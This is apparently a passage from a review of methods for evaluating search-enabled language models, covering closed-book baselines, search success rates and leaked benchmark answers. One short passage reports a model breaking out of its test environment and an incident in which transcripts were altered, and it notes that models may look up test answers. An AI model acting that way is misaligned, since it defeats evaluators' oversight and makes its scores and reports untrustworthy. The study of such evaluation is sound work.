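The reference models also become more out of date with each edition. Arunkumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models predicted text less well the longer after their training period it was written. In a closed-book test, a reference model from 2025 may do worse in December than in September because it knows less about the background to the December news, even if the questions are equally hard. The evaluator would then wrongly raise the new model's score to compensate. Giving every model the article reduces this effect, though unfamiliar names and subjects may still make later articles harder for the older models to read.

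The same uncertainty affects the before-and-after gap, because it also compares questions from different periods. *Test of Time* (2025) describes this gap as a widely used sign of contamination. Lai and Huang recommend running one fixed set of questions repeatedly, adding a new set each time, and reporting the two separately. Contamination can then change scores only on the fixed set, and harder questions can change them only on the new set.

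## Separating what a model recalls from what it finds by searching

A model that can search the web for answers to a set of checked questions may still answer from memory, guess, or search only to confirm an answer it already has. Its score therefore doesn't measure only how well it searches.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models multiple-choice questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, which was after the models' training cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. Mistral Small was free to search but seems to have done so for only 39 of 191 questions. It got 38 of those right and another 42 right without searching, so more than half of its correct answers didn't come from search.

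The usual remedy is to also run the questions closed-book, without search. The closed-book score estimates how many answers the model can produce by itself, and the difference between the two scores shows how much search adds. Both runs need the same questions, because a model may know much more about one set of events than another.

### Making sure that search is off

Companies run their search tools on their own servers, so an evaluator sees only what the service reports. If a service runs searches it doesn't report, the closed-book score includes answers from the web, and the evaluator overestimates what the model remembers.

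Even declared searches can be hard to detect. Pathirage and Srijomkwan had to rely on a different sign for each company, such as extra blocks of content in Claude's output. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their program marked all 400 responses as having used search because it looked for something that every response contains. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, reports in *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services return the queries and cited pages but not the passages the model read.

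The safest closed-book test uses a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection. For a commercial model, the evaluator can use the API with every tool turned off and include questions about minor events from the day before. For example, a model's training data can't include yesterday's changes to Skarholm's ferry timetable, so if the model keeps giving the new departure times, it is getting information from another source.

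### LiveNewsBench

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, ran their questions both ways. Their software writes the questions from recent news in six steps.

1. Collect major events from Wikipedia's daily summaries of current events.
2. Have GPT-4.1 turn each summary into a search query, and look for articles from about 100 approved news outlets, dated from 3 days before the event to 11 days after it.
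3. Download archived copies of these articles and of the news articles Wikipedia cites. GPT-4.1 removes those about other events, which leaves an average of 5.3 per event.
4. Have GPT-5.1 draft several questions about the event and pick the best. The question must combine facts from more than one article and have a short answer that won't change.
5. Have GPT-5.1 answer the question again from the articles, and keep it only if the two answers agree.
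6. Have GPT-5.1 check the question against a reworded copy of the rules.

One rule rejects questions that a model could answer with knowledge from before April 2025. GPT-5.1 applies the rule without searching for older pages. The date is also too early for some of the tested models. GPT-5.2's cutoff is August 2025, so it might answer a question about a fact from June 2025 without searching, and the rule would allow that question.

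The test set has 340 questions about events from November and December 2025. One of the researchers read through them, accepting or rejecting each without editing it, until 200 had passed. About 15% were rejected. An outside researcher who checked 100 of the questions rejected 19% and agreed with the first researcher in 92% of cases. The whole release, which also includes several hundred training questions about earlier events, cost about $700. Zhang and colleagues plan to update it every three months.

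In the main test, a model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages before answering, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. On the 200 verified questions, accuracy ranged from 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning turned on. GPT-5.2 reached 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service. Without searching, the nine models tested scored between 3.5% and 21.5%.

To see whether older benchmarks also separate recall from search, Zhang and colleagues had models answer *FreshQA*'s fixed questions without searching. The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the models answered correctly.

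| Model | LiveNewsBench | FreshQA, all questions | FreshQA, fast-changing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 72.2 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | 65.7 | 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 70.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 10.0 | 61.0 | 40.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro answers 74.3% of FreshQA questions correctly without search, but the benchmark deliberately includes questions whose answers never change. The fast-changing questions are a fairer test, and the model still gets 46.8% of them right. Zhang and colleagues explain that many of these answers change slowly or predictably.

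Memory doesn't explain all of the remaining 26-point difference, because LiveNewsBench questions usually combine several facts and are harder to answer with or without search. But high closed-book scores on FreshQA leave little room to measure how much searching helps. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on about 50 FreshQA questions chosen because their answers change quickly. The model scored 69.4% closed-book and 85.7% with search.

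### Guessing and memory

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly by guessing from older knowledge, without remembering the event. One LiveNewsBench question asks which US agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. Several leading models correctly answered the CIA without searching. Zhang and colleagues read the responses and found that the models had inferred this from the agency's long history of covert operations abroad, so the correct answer isn't evidence of contamination.

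A model released before the events in the test gives a rough idea of how many answers can be guessed. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, at least six months before those events, and it scored 14.0%. It must have guessed those answers or worked them out from older facts. GPT-5.2 scored 7.5 points higher, which could come from memory or from better guessing. With 200 questions, the margin of error on that difference is also about 7.5 points, so there may be no real difference.

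Guessing is much easier with answer options. Pathirage and Srijomkwan included the option "Not enough information to answer", and without search the five models chose it for 43% to 77% of the news questions. When they picked one of the other four options, they were right 69% to 79% of the time. One question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Indian dealers quote gold by the 10 grams and silver by the kilogram, so a model can infer from the unit that the answer is gold.

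When a model correctly answers a question about events after its published cutoff without searching, it may be recalling the answer rather than guessing. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest published cutoff among their models. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search, and they used this 23.3% to estimate how much a model can infer. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the same published cutoff as Luna, apparently recalled some news from later months when Li, Wan and colleagues tested it for *FinCutBench*. Some of Luna's 24 correct answers may therefore have been recalled rather than inferred.

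An evaluator can check whether a model remembers an event by asking for details that are hard to guess. A model that remembers reports of the dock strike may know where the dock was or who revealed the attack, while one that guessed "the CIA" probably won't. An evaluator can also compare scores on events from different months. Braintrust ran 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions on newer models in August 2026. Without searching, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of the questions about May 2025 and 34% of those about December. The same software wrote all the questions, so the May ones shouldn't be much easier to guess, and memory probably explains most of the difference.

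Braintrust's results also show why the closed-book run has to be repeated for every new model. Across all months, closed-book accuracy ranged from 2.8% for GLM-5.2 to 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, so Terra answered about half the questions correctly without searching, even though the test was designed to require it.

### Estimating how often search succeeds

Let *k* be a model's closed-book accuracy, A its accuracy with search, and *s* its success rate with search on the questions it couldn't answer closed-book. Assume that a model which can answer a question closed-book also answers it correctly with search. Those questions then contribute *k* to the score. The model answers a share *s* of the remaining 1 − *k*, so

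A = *k* + (1 − *k*)*s*

which rearranges to

*s* = (A − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

On LiveNewsBench, GPT-5.2 answered 43 of the 200 questions closed-book and 148 with search. If it kept all 43, search supplied 105 of the other 157 answers:

*s* = (0.740 − 0.215) / (1 − 0.215) ≈ 0.67

The table applies the formula to all nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested both ways. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Closed-book (*k*) | With search (A) | Success rate of search (*s*) |
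|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 10.0 | 84.5 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 12.0 | 83.0 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | 72.5 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 60.5 | 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 49.5 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 48.0 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 27.0 | 19 |

Simply subtracting *k* from A would penalize models that know more, because they have less room to improve. For example, search added 46 points for Qwen3 8B and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini had a slightly higher success rate on the questions it didn't already know.

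The formula can mislead when two models know very different amounts. In Braintrust's run with You.com's search tool, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 79.2%. Their closed-book scores were 50.7% and 2.8%, so *s* is 69% for Terra and 79% for GLM. But Terra had already answered half of the questions without searching, probably the easier half, so its *s* is based on harder questions than GLM's, and GLM's higher *s* doesn't show that it searches better.

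A fairer comparison uses only questions that neither model answered closed-book. A benchmark can also remove questions that models can answer this way before testing begins. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI systems use long records, had three models attempt its 1,604 questions without the records, with the option to decline. It then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. Requiring two correct answers avoids dropping a question because of one lucky guess, but a model outside the panel may still know the answers to some of the remaining questions.

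### What the success rate includes

The success rate *s* measures a whole system, including the search engine and the software that connects the model to it. Kimi K2 Thinking used the wrong format for its search or page requests on 44% of the LiveNewsBench questions, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably explains much of Kimi's low score. Changing the software can also have a large effect. GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. Those services had no fixed limit on searches, so the comparison isn't controlled.

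A high *s* also doesn't show that a model can carry out a long search. LiveNewsBench questions are meant to take several searches, and Zhang and colleagues point out that every model did better with seven searches than with one. But GPT-4.1 scored 62.5% with one search and only 66.5% with seven. The largest gains came from open models that often broke the one-search limit, which counted as failure. Many of the questions therefore seem to need only one good query.

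Studies disagree about why models that can search still give wrong answers. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) had people sort four models' wrong answers by cause. Most came from badly written queries or poor sources, and fewer than a fifth came from failing to use good evidence that the search had returned. Hu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often failed after retrieving the necessary evidence, usually because other pages contradicted it.

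Different kinds of questions probably explain the disagreement. Kale asks simple lookups, such as who currently runs a company, while Hu and colleagues often ask questions that require a model to combine pages or choose between conflicting ones. Even a simple lookup can fail if the model doesn't open the pages it finds. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. It searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. In their tests on seven model configurations, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it.

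### When search loses an answer the model had

The formula for A assumes that search never loses a known answer. In practice, a model may know the right answer, read a wrong or outdated page, and change its mind. If *l* is the share of known answers lost in this way, the formula becomes

A = *k*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *k*)*s*

Ignoring these losses makes *s* look too low, because search must have supplied more new answers to reach the same total.

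Kale measured the losses on questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran searches on 243 questions that it had answered correctly without search, and it got 33 of them wrong (14%). GPT-5 mini got 26 of 244 wrong (11%). A few of these answers might also have changed on a second run without search. If GPT-5.2 lost 12% of its known answers on LiveNewsBench, its success rate would be about 70% instead of 67%.

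That correction is small because GPT-5.2 answered few of the questions correctly without search. It would matter more for a model like Terra, which scored 50.7% closed-book. The evaluator can avoid the assumption by comparing the two runs question by question and counting how many answers changed from wrong to right with search and how many changed from right to wrong.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a much harsher experiment on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that usually take a long search. The researchers used *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version in which models search a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. They removed every document that supported a correct answer and left only irrelevant or misleading ones, so the models could still search but couldn't find the evidence.

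MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly closed-book, but only 8.0% with the evidence blocked. The average for six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. In both conditions, a question counted as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. MiniMax must have lost at least four-fifths of the answers it could give closed-book, so the assumption fails here.

The researchers conclude that models use search mainly to confirm guesses they have already made, and do badly when they can't. They also found that more than half of the models' queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a person with a good hunch would also search to confirm it.

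The instructions may explain part of the fall. In the closed-book test, the researchers told the models to make their best guess when uncertain. For searching, they used their standard instructions, which were to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model might therefore have withheld a correct guess when it found no support for it. The experiment shows that searching can make models miss many questions they could answer from memory, but Kale's 11% to 14% is a better guide to ordinary searches, where the evidence is usually available.

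### How LiveBrowseComp limits prior knowledge

Another way to keep models from answering from memory is to write questions that almost no model can answer without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* does this with 335 questions that depend on recent and mostly obscure facts. Invented facts would also be unknown to models, but a model couldn't find them on the web.

The facts come from six public databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The date filter discards events whose main facts could have been known more than 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. The obscurity filter scores each event by measures suited to its source, such as favoring films with few votes and no box-office income. It reduced about 459,000 news articles to about 1,000 by removing junk pages and world headlines. A third filter removes facts that may change,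 such as a film's total earnings.

The obscurity filter works differently for some subjects. It gives extra points to sports events that are finals or draw more than 50,000 spectators, and more points to stronger earthquakes. This scoring helps ensure that reliable reports exist, but it favors events people are more likely to have heard of.

Paid writers then turned the events into questions with several clues. At least one clue had to depend on a fact from the past 90 days. Other people checked each question in three ways.

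- They followed the evidence to the answer and looked for other answers that would also fit. Four models suggested candidates in eight attempts each.
- Three people tried to solve the question by searching. If any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the question was too easy.
- For each recent page in the evidence, they searched for an older page that could replace it. If they could replace every recent page, they discarded the question.

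The last check goes further than those of most benchmarks because it searches older sources for the information instead of relying on the page's date. But a question still passes if just one recent page has no older substitute, even when the answer is old. In one published example, the clues begin with a software flaw from 2026 but lead to an older flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is the year 2020. A model might recognize the older flaw from its description or guess the year.

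In practice, all the tested models scored below 2% closed-book, although the instructions urged them to guess. With *k* this small, the score with search is almost the same as *s*. GPT-5.4 had the highest score with search, averaging 43.2% over four attempts per question. Even if it knew 2% of the answers, *s* would be 42%. The score therefore depends very little on remembered answers, though it still depends on the search engine and software.

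### Why scores are lower than on BrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* reports that eleven models with search score 13.8 to 35.8 points lower on its benchmark than on BrowseComp, although it also describes the drop as about 25 to 40 points. DeepSeek V3.2 has the smallest drop, from 51.4% to 37.6%, and Seed 2.0 has the largest, from 77.3% to 41.5%.

The paper also says that a model's rank on BrowseComp no longer reliably predicts its rank on the new test. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order. That is weaker than the 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, but still fairly strong. The three best models on BrowseComp are also the three best on *LiveBrowseComp*. Much of the change comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which moves from last among the 11 models to sixth. The correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.77 with that model and 0.92 without it.

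The more important claim is that scores fall because models can no longer rely on memory. The formula for *s* gives a rough test of this. If known answers were the only difference between the benchmarks, a model's success rate on the BrowseComp questions it couldn't answer closed-book should be close to its *LiveBrowseComp* score. The table compares the two, in percentages, for the six models with published closed-book scores.

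| Model | BrowseComp, closed-book | BrowseComp, with search | Estimated *s* on BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 58 | 33.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 50 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 50 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 51 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 29 | 28.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 48 | 28.5 |

MiniMax fits the explanation almost exactly. Removing the known answers still leaves a difference of 12 to 24 points for the other five models. The true difference is probably larger, because the closed-book scores count a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeds, while the scores with search are averages. This makes *k* too high and *s* too low. If a model knew an answer but got it wrong when searching, that would also make *s* too low.

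Something else must therefore account for much of the fall. Partial knowledge is one possible cause, and it would support the paper's argument. A model that can't name the answer may still know which companies or films to look up first, but this helps less with new and obscure subjects. Search-time contamination is another possible cause, because BrowseComp has been public since 2025 and a search may return its published answers. The new questions may also be harder.

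To test whether the difference in scores came from difficulty, the researchers had people who hadn't written any of the questions try both benchmarks using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, and took about the same time on each. This is good evidence against a large difference in general difficulty, which makes it hard to explain by difficulty alone why a model's score would fall by half.

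The one-point difference between people's scores on the two benchmarks is uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how many questions people attempted. If they attempted 100 from each benchmark, the margin of error would be about 13 points. The true difference could then be large enough to explain DeepSeek V3.2's 13.8-point fall, but not most of the other models' falls.

Questions that are equally hard for people also may not be equally hard for models. The subjects differ, since *LiveBrowseComp* draws heavily on databases of films, games and software flaws, and results vary a lot by subject. Kimi K2.5 scored 66.7% on sports and 21.8% on entertainment, although some subjects may have few questions. The one search service that all the models used may also lack obscure new pages, or the software may fail to read them, while a person can open them in an ordinary browser.

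A little-known film from 2026 is both newer and more obscure than the subject of a typical BrowseComp question, so the lower scores don't show whether recency or obscurity matters. To separate the two, an evaluator could choose equally obscure films from 2019 and 2026 in the same database, write the same kind of question about each, and test the model on both sets with and without search.

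## Keeping leaked answers out of the search tool

Search-time contamination can happen even when the questions are written from new pages, because a question and its answer may be online by the day of the test, where the model can find them. A test that allows search therefore needs two date limits, one for the answers and one for the pages the model can search.

### Two dates for one test

Suppose the *Maren Lisle* damages its hull in September 2026, and on September 25 Skarholm's newspaper reports that the council has chartered a replacement, the *Tove Brand*. An evaluator writes a question asking for the replacement's name and later publishes the full set of questions and answers.

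| Date in 2026 | Event | May the model search text from this day? |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Release of the newest model in the test | Yes, as background |
| September 4 | Start date for new answers | Yes |
| September 25 | The newspaper names the *Tove Brand* | Yes, the model needs this article |
| October 5 | The evaluator starts writing questions | Preferably not, since drafts can leak |
| October 20 | The question set and answers go online | No |
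| November 10 | The evaluator runs the test | No |

Let S be the start date, *a* the day the answer first became public, *c* the last day of searchable text and Q the day the question set went online. The test needs

S ≤ *a* ≤ *c* < Q

Here *c* can be any day from September 25 to October 19, and October 4 would be a cautious choice. Requiring S ≤ *a* keeps the answer out of the models' training data, and requiring *c* < Q keeps the published answers out of the search results. If the model searches the live web on November 10, *c* is November 10 and *c* < Q no longer holds.

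Restricting the search doesn't help with later models, since one released in December may have learned about the *Tove Brand* in training.

### What happened when researchers blocked a known site

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, measured the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025). The team tested three search-enabled systems from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts; SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers; and GPQA, a science test. They counted a question as contaminated if the system retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

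This happened for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of the attempts at GPQA. In one HLE example, the system worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset and gave that instead.

To check whether the contaminated questions were simply easier, the team blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the overall HLE score would fall by only about half a point, because these questions make up 3.4% of the benchmark (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5). That is still enough to change the order of two closely matched systems.

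Han and colleagues also restricted the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release. On HLE and SimpleQA, the systems scored lower than with unrestricted search, most visibly the one designed for long research tasks, so pages published after the release seem to have helped. Some of these pages may have contained copied answers, but others may have been legitimate new sources. Perplexity's date filter can also let through pages with no date information, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much leaked from other sites.

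### Three levels of contamination

Han and colleagues identified copies by their web addresses alone. This method misses a question quoted on a forum, and it doesn't show whether the page contained the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined the pages themselves in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026) and distinguished three levels of contamination.

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that points to a benchmark. Software checks addresses for benchmark names and for sites that often host test questions, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the study site Quizlet.
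- **Question-context leakage:** a page the system opens contains the question's wording, or the passage it came from, but not the answer. Software finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, makes this judgment.

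On one benchmark, the judge found 83.3% of the explicit leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, people confirmed about 95% of the cases it reported.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that plans and carries out many searches before answering. They used six medical benchmarks, partly because exam websites and forums often copy medical questions. The table gives percentages, with the two leakage columns calculated from the published counts.

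| Benchmark | Questions | Benchmark address in results | Explicit answer found | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 29.8 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| HLE, medical part | 149 | 48.3 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
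| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 40.6 |

Leaked material clearly helped the agent only when it included an explicit answer. On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions for which it found an explicit answer and about 85% of the rest. When a benchmark's web address appeared in the search results, accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. Accuracy was often lower when the agent found a question without its answer, perhaps because it searched longer on questions that were hard for it.

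Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on HLE. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score of 24.8% on all 149 HLE questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which no benchmark address appeared. But those 77 may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer for only three HLE questions, so explicit leaks can have added at most two points to its HLE score.

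The effect may have been larger on MedMCQA. The leaks added about 2.5 points to the agent's score if it would otherwise have done as well on the exposed questions as on the others, and more than 5 if it would have done only as well as it did without search. Rerunning the exposed questions with the pages that leaked the answers blocked, as Han and colleagues did with Hugging Face, would narrow this range.

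A system can find many leaked answers and gain little from them. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Another system, Valyu, found none of the MedQA answers, probably because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from those papers.

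Questions written from the news need different detection rules. The model should open the article that names the *Tove Brand*, even though that article contains both the question's context and its answer. The evaluator should look for pages that copy the question set rather than pages that support the answer.

New questions have also had less time to spread than the old medical exams, but this protection doesn't last. Angulo and colleagues argue that search-time contamination is a property of a particular test run, not of the benchmark. A question may be safe when it is released and exposed a week later, so the evaluator has to check and report each run separately.

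### Why a search engine's date filter isn't enough

Many search engines let users exclude pages dated after a chosen day, which seems an easy way to set *c*. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. These questions test whether a model could have predicted an event, so the model should see only what was public on the day the question opened.

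The team took questions settled between 2021 and 2025 from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each one, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the team collected about 100 pages dated before the question opened. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read the pages and rated any later information on a scale from 0 (none or irrelevant) to 4 (reveals the answer), with 3 meaning a major clue.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
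|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's ratings matched human ones on 76.1% of a sample of 134 pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighboring ratings. The percentages for questions are high partly because a question counts even if only one of about 100 pages leaks the answer. A model that opens five pages would see a leak less often.

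To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score. If a model gives event *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over *n* questions is

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

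The team had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training data ended. Its score (lower is better) was 0.244 without pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information. With pages rated 3 or 4, the score improved to 0.108. With only pages rated 4, it was slightly worse, at 0.129, perhaps because the model had fewer sources to confirm the answer.

This result overstates how much a date filter would typically change a forecasting score. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and in the leaky condition the model received only leaky pages, about five per question. In an ordinary search, those pages would be mixed with many clean ones. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

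Even a partial clue can improve a forecast's Brier score a lot, because the score squares the error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows this for leaks through training data, and the same arithmetic applies to search. If a forecast made without leaked information is 60% and the event happens, the loss is 0.16. A clue that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, reduces the loss to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement.

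El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for later information to get past the filters.

- **Updated pages.** For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the search returned a database first published in 2017. Its owners had added launches up to 2023.
- **Related content.** The search also returned a 2016 article whose own text was old, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
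- **Missing events.** For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and listed no war. A model could infer that the answer was no.
- **Wrong dates.** One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.

The filters leaked less for recent dates. About 46% of the pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025 questions, probably because site owners had less time to update the newer pages. A filter that has to hide only the three weeks between October 20 and November 10 should leak even less, though the study didn't test such short periods.

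These results concern an upper date limit, which is meant to hide everything after a certain day. An evaluator choosing fresh pages to write questions from uses a lower limit instead, to exclude everything before a certain day. An old page with a new paragraph gets past an upper limit, but a lower limit based on its publication date would reject it. A reprint with a new date gets past a lower limit, though the study doesn't measure how often that happens. Wrong dates can defeat either limit, so the evaluator has to compare several dating signals when collecting pages.

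The 71% and 81% also don't estimate how often a model would find the answers to a new question set, because in forecasting any later news about the event is a leak. The Skarholm test allows news about the *Tove Brand* and bans only copies of the questions and answers.

### Blocklists and transcripts

A blocklist excludes certain sites or addresses from the search tool's results. It takes few resources, works with live search and can prevent the most obvious leaks. But the evaluator has to know where copies of the benchmark are. Han and colleagues found that third parties had uploaded copies of benchmarks whose official versions were available only on request. Some had also removed the canary string, a unique code that benchmark writers include so that developers can find the data and leave it out of training.

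Blocking whole sites makes the test less realistic, because Hugging Face and GitHub also host software manuals and other material that people use in ordinary searches. This would hardly affect a question about a ferry, but it could make a question about new software impossible to answer. Blocking only the addresses of known copies keeps more of this material available but misses more of the leaked copies.

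Evaluators can also inspect the transcript, the record of what the model searched for, opened and wrote. Software can look for the exact question in the retrieved text, and people or another model can review the suspicious cases. This leaves the search unchanged, so it doesn't make the test less realistic. But it finds leaks only after the test, so evaluators then have to drop the affected questions, mark them wrong or run them again with the page blocked. Dropping them changes which questions count, and marking them wrong penalizes a model that could have answered without the leak.

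Inspection also requires a full transcript. Wang and colleagues could get only the final answers, summaries and visited URLs from the commercial agents, so they had to match the questions against the visited pages and check the matches by hand. Angulo and colleagues note that a transcript isn't reliable evidence if the model has broken out of its test environment. In a July 2026 incident, investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Angulo and colleagues also don't consider it a safeguard to tell the model not to look for the answers, because that works only if the model obeys.

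Researchers can combine the two methods. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can build cheap tools for large jobs, used an extensive blocklist to hide the test's answers and any models trained on them. Because the list might be incomplete, it also used another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, to examine the files, reasoning and actions from all 60 runs.

### Fixed document collections

An evaluator can avoid the live web by giving every model the same stored documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* does this for BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions came without the pages that support their answers. To find those pages, the BrowseComp-Plus team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to search for evidence. This failed for 124 questions, and for another 137 the team couldn't download all the pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions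 and looking for missing evidence, and they kept 830 of the questions.

The collection also needed misleading pages, or the evidence would have been too easy to find. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each of those. The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has about 6 documents with evidence and 76 that are related but unhelpful.

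With a fixed collection of pages, researchers can change only the search engine and measure the effect. With BM25, which matches words, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. With a search engine that uses a language model to compare meanings, it answered 70.1% correctly, with slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 35.4%. Researchers can also remove evidence from the collection to see whether a model can still answer from memory.

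Searching this collection is considerably less realistic than searching the web. Its hundred thousand documents are a tiny part of the web, and the team chose them to fit the questions. Every answer is in the collection, and the team removed questions whose evidence o3 and the students couldn't find. In the main experiments, the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, which hid the answer for 13.5% of the questions. A model that does well here may still struggle when a web search returns advertisements, broken pages or no useful results.

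*CORE* (November 2026), a study of search agents, uses two general-purpose collections that others had built. Its agents search a copy of English Wikipedia from November 1, 2023, to answer 232 BrowseComp questions. It also uses BrowseComp-Plus questions that another team had adapted to ClimbMix, a web collection of about 553 million documents. That team kept a question only if ClimbMix supported every step of the reasoning. A large independent collection is more realistic because nobody chose its documents to fit the questions, but it limits which questions the test can include.

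A fixed collection can still contain leaked answers. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus were collected from the web after BrowseComp's questions were public, so they don't meet the requirement that *c* < Q. But the evaluator can search the whole collection once for copies of the questions instead of checking every run. The 2023 Wikipedia copy does meet the requirement, but it has no answers that are new to a model from 2026, so a test of newer pages needs a newer collection.

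### Frozen snapshots

A frozen snapshot works like a very large fixed collection of web pages, stored as they were on a chosen date. Unlike a date filter, it returns the old version of a page, so updates made after that date shouldn't appear. The search company Exa (2026) launched such a service, Exa Snapshot, as a research preview on September 17. The user picks a date and time, and the service searches page versions stored over two decades.

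*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft. Agents may search for published methods, but the search tool has a date limit of October 1, 2026. The software adds this limit to every request without showing it to the agent, and the agent's workspace has no other connection to the internet. Anyone who runs the benchmark with search must use a snapshot from before the tasks' release.

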